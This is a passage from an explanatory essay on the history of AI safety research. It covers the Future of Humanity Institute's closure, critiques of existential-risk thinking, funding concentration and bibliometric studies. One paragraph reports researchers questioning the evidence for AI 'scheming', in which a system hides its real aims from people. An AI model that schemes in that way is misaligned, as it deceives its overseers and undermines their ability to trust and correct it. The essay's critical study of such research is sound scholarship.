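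- **June 2022:** The staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.
- **Late 2022:** The business empire of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had planned to give heavily to causes like the Institute's, collapsed in a fraud.
- **January 2023:** Bostrom published an offensive email he had written in 1996, and the university suspended him during an investigation.
- **August 2023:** The investigation ended in his favour, and he returned to work.
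- **Late 2023:** The faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.
- **16 April 2024:** The Institute closed.

In a farewell notice on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute attributed its closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford gave a vaguer explanation, saying that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided after such consideration to close the Institute. It also recognised the Institute's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom told Ough that the university had told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the Institute.

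The staff had many stories about the university's bureaucracy. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the Institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, who led a successful project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. A donor offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. Bostrom thought the faculty's habits came from hiring people to teach ancient philosophy for forty years. He preferred contracts of two or three years, and the Institute renewed only about 30 per cent of them.

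Staff also acknowledged faults on the Institute's side. Sandberg wrote that it had put too little effort into university politics, had made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford, and had kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set the Institute back by about a year. The Institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, a request that staff said was badly received.

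In 1996 Bostrom, aged 23, wrote in an email to the Extropians' list that black people are less intelligent than white people. He added that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. He says he apologised within a day. In January 2023 he learned that Émile Torres, a critic who had once supported his ideas, was likely to publish the email. He published it himself with an apology, in which he repudiated it as disgusting and attributed some differences in ability to unequal education, nutrition and health care. He wrote that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Some of his staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it insensitive. The university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere.

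The freeze came about two years before either the email or Bankman-Fried's fraud, so neither can have started the decline, though they may have made the Institute harder to defend at the end. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had influenced the decision to close the Institute, and the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it has not explained the freeze either. Ough sent detailed questions and received only the statement quoted above, so almost everything known about the faculty's conduct comes from people who lost their jobs.

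A long quarrel over administration is the best-supported explanation for the closure. Some staff suspected jealousy or a personal grudge, but they had no direct evidence. Hostility to the subject seems an unlikely cause. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied the long-run future but wrote in a more conventional academic style, outlasted Bostrom's institute in the same faculty. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory there for "big-picture thinking" about AI. At a pub gathering afterwards, Ord called the closure "over-determined".

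### Values and origins

*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar at the Institute, and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised the field as a whole. It argued that the leading approach to existential risk combines transhumanism, longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks) and a form of utilitarianism on which more happy lives make a better world. According to the paper, few people accept all three, yet these values help determine what counts as a catastrophe and which dangers come first, so a small and unusual group is making choices for everyone else.

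Bostrom's definition of existential risk is a good example for them because it counts lost potential as well as extinction. The usual reply is that most of the practical advice does not depend on the philosophy. Seth Baum, who had reviewed *Global Catastrophic Risks*, later reached a similar conclusion. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view that concern for the near future justifies most measures against global catastrophes, but a few make sense only for the sake of the long term.

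Whether the reply works depends on how probable the danger is. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which people can care about without a theory about future generations. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, fewer than many ordinary causes of death account for each year. Anyone who wants to give such a risk priority over malaria has to count the people who might live later. So readers can ignore Cremer and Kemp's objection if they think AI is quite likely to end in disaster, but not if they think that is extremely unlikely.

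Cremer also told Ough that much of the Institute's research was of low quality. She objected to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, and thought researchers should study the institutions and incentives that raise the overall level of risk. People at the Institute usually answered that such work was valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small group. That answer was fair in 2006, when the Institute had a handful of researchers, but less convincing by 2019, when it had forty.

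Torres objects to where the ideas came from. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru traced the concern about AI and extinction to a "bundle" of seven movements, beginning with transhumanism and the Extropians and ending with effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and other critics also cited Bostrom's email and apology as evidence that longtermism is a hateful form of eugenics.

The historical connection to transhumanism is clear, since Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. But an argument can be sound whatever its author once believed, and the worry also had other sources. In 1995, before that association existed, Russell's textbook discussed what would happen if AI succeeded. Transhumanism also gave its followers reasons to welcome superintelligence, so Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings went against the hopes of their own movement.

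Torres is more convincing about definitions. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential catastrophes includes "crunches", so a permanent ban on technologies that might make people more than human would count as an existential catastrophe. The argument for eventually building a superintelligent machine depends partly on this definition, although the argument that such a machine could kill everyone does not.

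### A close community and its funders

In a sociological criticism, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of these: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. These activities support one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, find like-minded people on a forum, take a job at an AI company, and read safety papers on the same forum in the evenings. The community's members also work in universities and policy organisations, where they influence people who have never seen the forum.

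The field's money also comes from a small group. According to Transformer, US government agencies have shown little interest in research on making advanced AI pursue human aims, and most independent groups rely on donors with strong ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer. It contributed to the first AI safety grants in 2015, paid for the Institute's expansion, and helped fund Grace's 2023 survey. Outsiders looking for independent confirmation that the field matters will therefore often find sources funded by the same donor.

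Some researchers worry that this affects results as well as priorities. In a paper quoted by Transformer, they compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from people, with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the apes did. They wrote that most papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They asked for more careful evidence because they took the danger seriously.

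Defenders answer that the field is small because for years hardly anyone else would join it, and that people who know one another can work faster. Academics in other subjects also tend to know, fund and marry one another. All this is true, and a close community can still be right, but outsiders have less reason to trust its agreement. The objection matters least for arguments like Good's or Bostrom's, which anyone can read and attack, as McDermott, Davis and Thorstad did, and much more for an experiment inside a company on a model that nobody else can use.

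### Counting papers and collaborations

Publication statistics give a less personal view of the field's place in scholarship. In July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, and found 3,437 documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped documents that cited the same works and discarded irrelevant groups, such as papers in which the "existential risk" was a patient's illness. This left 1,105 documents in ten groups.

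The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the most prominent danger, with climate change a close second. The annual totals include some documents that mention the terms only in passing, but the growth is real. It made Bostrom's joke about dung beetles less apt, though 150 documents a year is still very few for a subject that is supposed to concern everyone.

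Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60 per cent of the field's publications. Around 75 per cent of authors were men, as were all of the ten most prolific. Many of those ten worked at four organisations, including the Institute. Five of the study's nine researchers, including Kemp, belonged to two of those organisations, so the study was itself largely the work of insiders. The field had no journal of its own. *Superintelligence* had more citations than any of the field's founding works.

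Refereed work on AI and extinction is not always better than unrefereed work. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two selective databases, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024. They found 233 entries, removed duplicates and papers mainly about something else, and had at least two of their team read each of the remaining 81. They reported many bold claims with little support, and frequent comparisons of machines with people. Some authors assumed that a dangerous machine would have to be conscious, and one expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

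Chalmers and Bostrom had both taken care to avoid that assumption, so some of these papers are weaker than the work that made the subject respectable. The way the reviewers selected papers probably made their verdict harsher. Their search terms included "existential risk" and "rogue AI", which many technical safety papers never use, and they left out books. Their aims probably also made it harsher, since they had set out to expose rhetoric and hidden assumptions and wanted attention to move from extinction to the power of large technology companies.

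#### The gap between safety and ethics

AI ethics developed alongside AI safety, mostly in response to present harms such as biased programs and police surveillance. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers in the two fields work together.

1. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025.
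2. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers.
3. They classed 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and 609 as mixed, depending on which keywords each contained.
4. They linked authors who had written papers together, keeping only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set.

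They found that 83.1 per cent of the links were between people on the same side. Safety researchers had 73.5 per cent of their links with one another, and ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher than both because it counts each link between the sides once, while that link counts in both sides' separate figures. The three figures are consistent if, for every 100 links between the sides, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which puts 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, within one side. If the same people had chosen partners at random, only about half of the links would have been within one side.

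The separation is therefore considerable, but the headline figure probably exaggerates it. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had a mixed record. The arithmetic above works only for links between two people who each belong to one side, so it seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to a side. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, which they took as a sign of fragility, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific authors, whichever side they are on.

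The number of safety papers matters more for academic standing than the gap does. Almost 2,900 papers purely about safety had appeared at these conferences, nearly 3 per cent of everything published there. In 2009 the AAAI panel could still treat the loss of control over machines as a worry from outside the profession. However, most of the newer papers may not be about superintelligence, since AI safety here includes ordinary problems such as programs that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

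The boundary also depends on how AI safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest account, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, research on biased programs is also AI safety, and the gap is a division within a single field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that many safety researchers and organisations do not talk as if they accepted the definition.

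### Who does the research in 2026

AI safety had no refereed conference entirely its own, which made its papers harder to collect than those in AI ethics. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) took 1,770 AI ethics papers from two refereed conferences. For AI safety, they started with 383 papers from an earlier review, most of them refereed, and added 1,397 from organisations and individual researchers.

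That makes 78 per cent of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety collection, but not all of this work avoids peer review, because many papers on an organisation's website also appear at a conference. On the other hand, the collection leaves out blog posts, where researchers discuss much of the newest work. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much of the field's research is never peer reviewed.

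Their list of sources gives a fair picture of who does the work. It includes companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Redwood Research, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Universities are still well represented, with groups in Berkeley, Montreal and Beijing among others. The list also includes the Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed a year earlier.

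Universities lost their lead mainly because of cost and speed. Transformer estimated that a leading model in 2025 needed more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Doctoral students in computer science earn about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, and only a company's own employees can fully examine its best models. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to accept a paper, which feels long to someone who expects machines to match people within two years. The reviewing is often poor too. So many overworked referees were giving papers to ChatGPT that one leading conference condemned the practice in its rules. Researchers across machine learning now post their papers online first, and safety researchers differ only in that more of them never seek formal publication.

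Companies also review research, but with different aims. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. Non-profits escape this pressure but can lose touch with neighbouring fields. Computational linguists complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing existing methods.

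Superintelligence research no longer depends on academic standing, because donors and companies pay for it and do not need a philosophy faculty's approval. Ord now works at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no connection to the university, and Bostrom told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia".

Academic standing still affects who listens to warnings about superintelligence. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Within months the president of the European Commission repeated it in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues, who criticise the idea, think that the well-known scientists who support such warnings give them considerable legitimacy. In 2024 the Commission chose one of those scientists, Yoshua Bengio, to chair a group drafting its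 rules for general-purpose AI. Some of the subject's standing comes from the reputations that Hinton and Bengio earned by making neural networks work, long before either said much about superintelligence.

Students have also entered the field in large numbers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, called safety a "super hot topic" in computer science departments. But she compared academics' earlier suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

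### Rival explanations of the rise

The four usual explanations for the subject's rise are better arguments, Oxford's reputation, rich donors, and progress in machine learning, and they fit different parts of the historical record.

The case that better arguments gave the subject its academic standing is strongest among philosophers. Chalmers's version of Good's argument was much clearer than the original, and it drew replies from people with no stake in the subject. But Good had published the central idea in 1965 and it was neglected for forty years, so a good idea was not enough. When Selman explained in 2015 why AI researchers had changed their minds, he did not mention a philosophical argument.

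Comparing Bostrom with Yudkowsky is the nearest thing to a test of how much Oxford mattered. They argued on the same mailing list, shared many ideas, and each led an organisation that relied on donations. Bostrom's organisation, at Oxford, could publish with the university's press and host conferences that established academics would attend, while Yudkowsky's mostly published its own papers. The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom also had a doctorate and was good at writing papers that philosophers recognised as philosophy. Chalmers also didn't need Oxford's help to be heard. If the subject had still depended on Oxford's name in 2024, closing the Institute should have hurt it more.

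The evidence for donors' influence is the simplest, because the dates match. Martin's gift created the Institute, Musk's paid for the first wave of AI safety grants, and Open Philanthropy's allowed the Institute to grow to 40 people. Money explains the number of jobs very well but academic acceptance less well, since nobody paid McDermott to write a technical report against Chalmers. Donors also had to hear of the subject from someone, and Musk had publicly praised Bostrom's book before he gave his $10 million.

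Progress in machine learning best explains why AI researchers changed their minds. Their forecasts changed sharply only in the survey that followed ChatGPT. The conference papers that Roytburg and Miller counted rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, although those totals include ethics papers and the conferences themselves were growing. But progress in machine learning cannot explain an institute founded in 2005, a book published in 2008 or an article written in 2010, when neural networks were still out of fashion. Nor can it explain why research on feeding people after a global disaster grew rapidly from 2015. Jehn and colleagues trace that research directly to the early writing on existential risk.

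The early rise therefore owed most to a few people with arguments, an Oxford affiliation and a donor, and the later one to AI systems that worked. It is harder to say what would have happened without the Institute. Ough thinks that people would still have come to study AI governance and the dangers of advanced AI, but later and with fewer trained researchers. That seems likely, because people would have asked the same questions after ChatGPT anyway. Bostrom, asked whether the Institute had been a success, told Ough that it was too early to tell.
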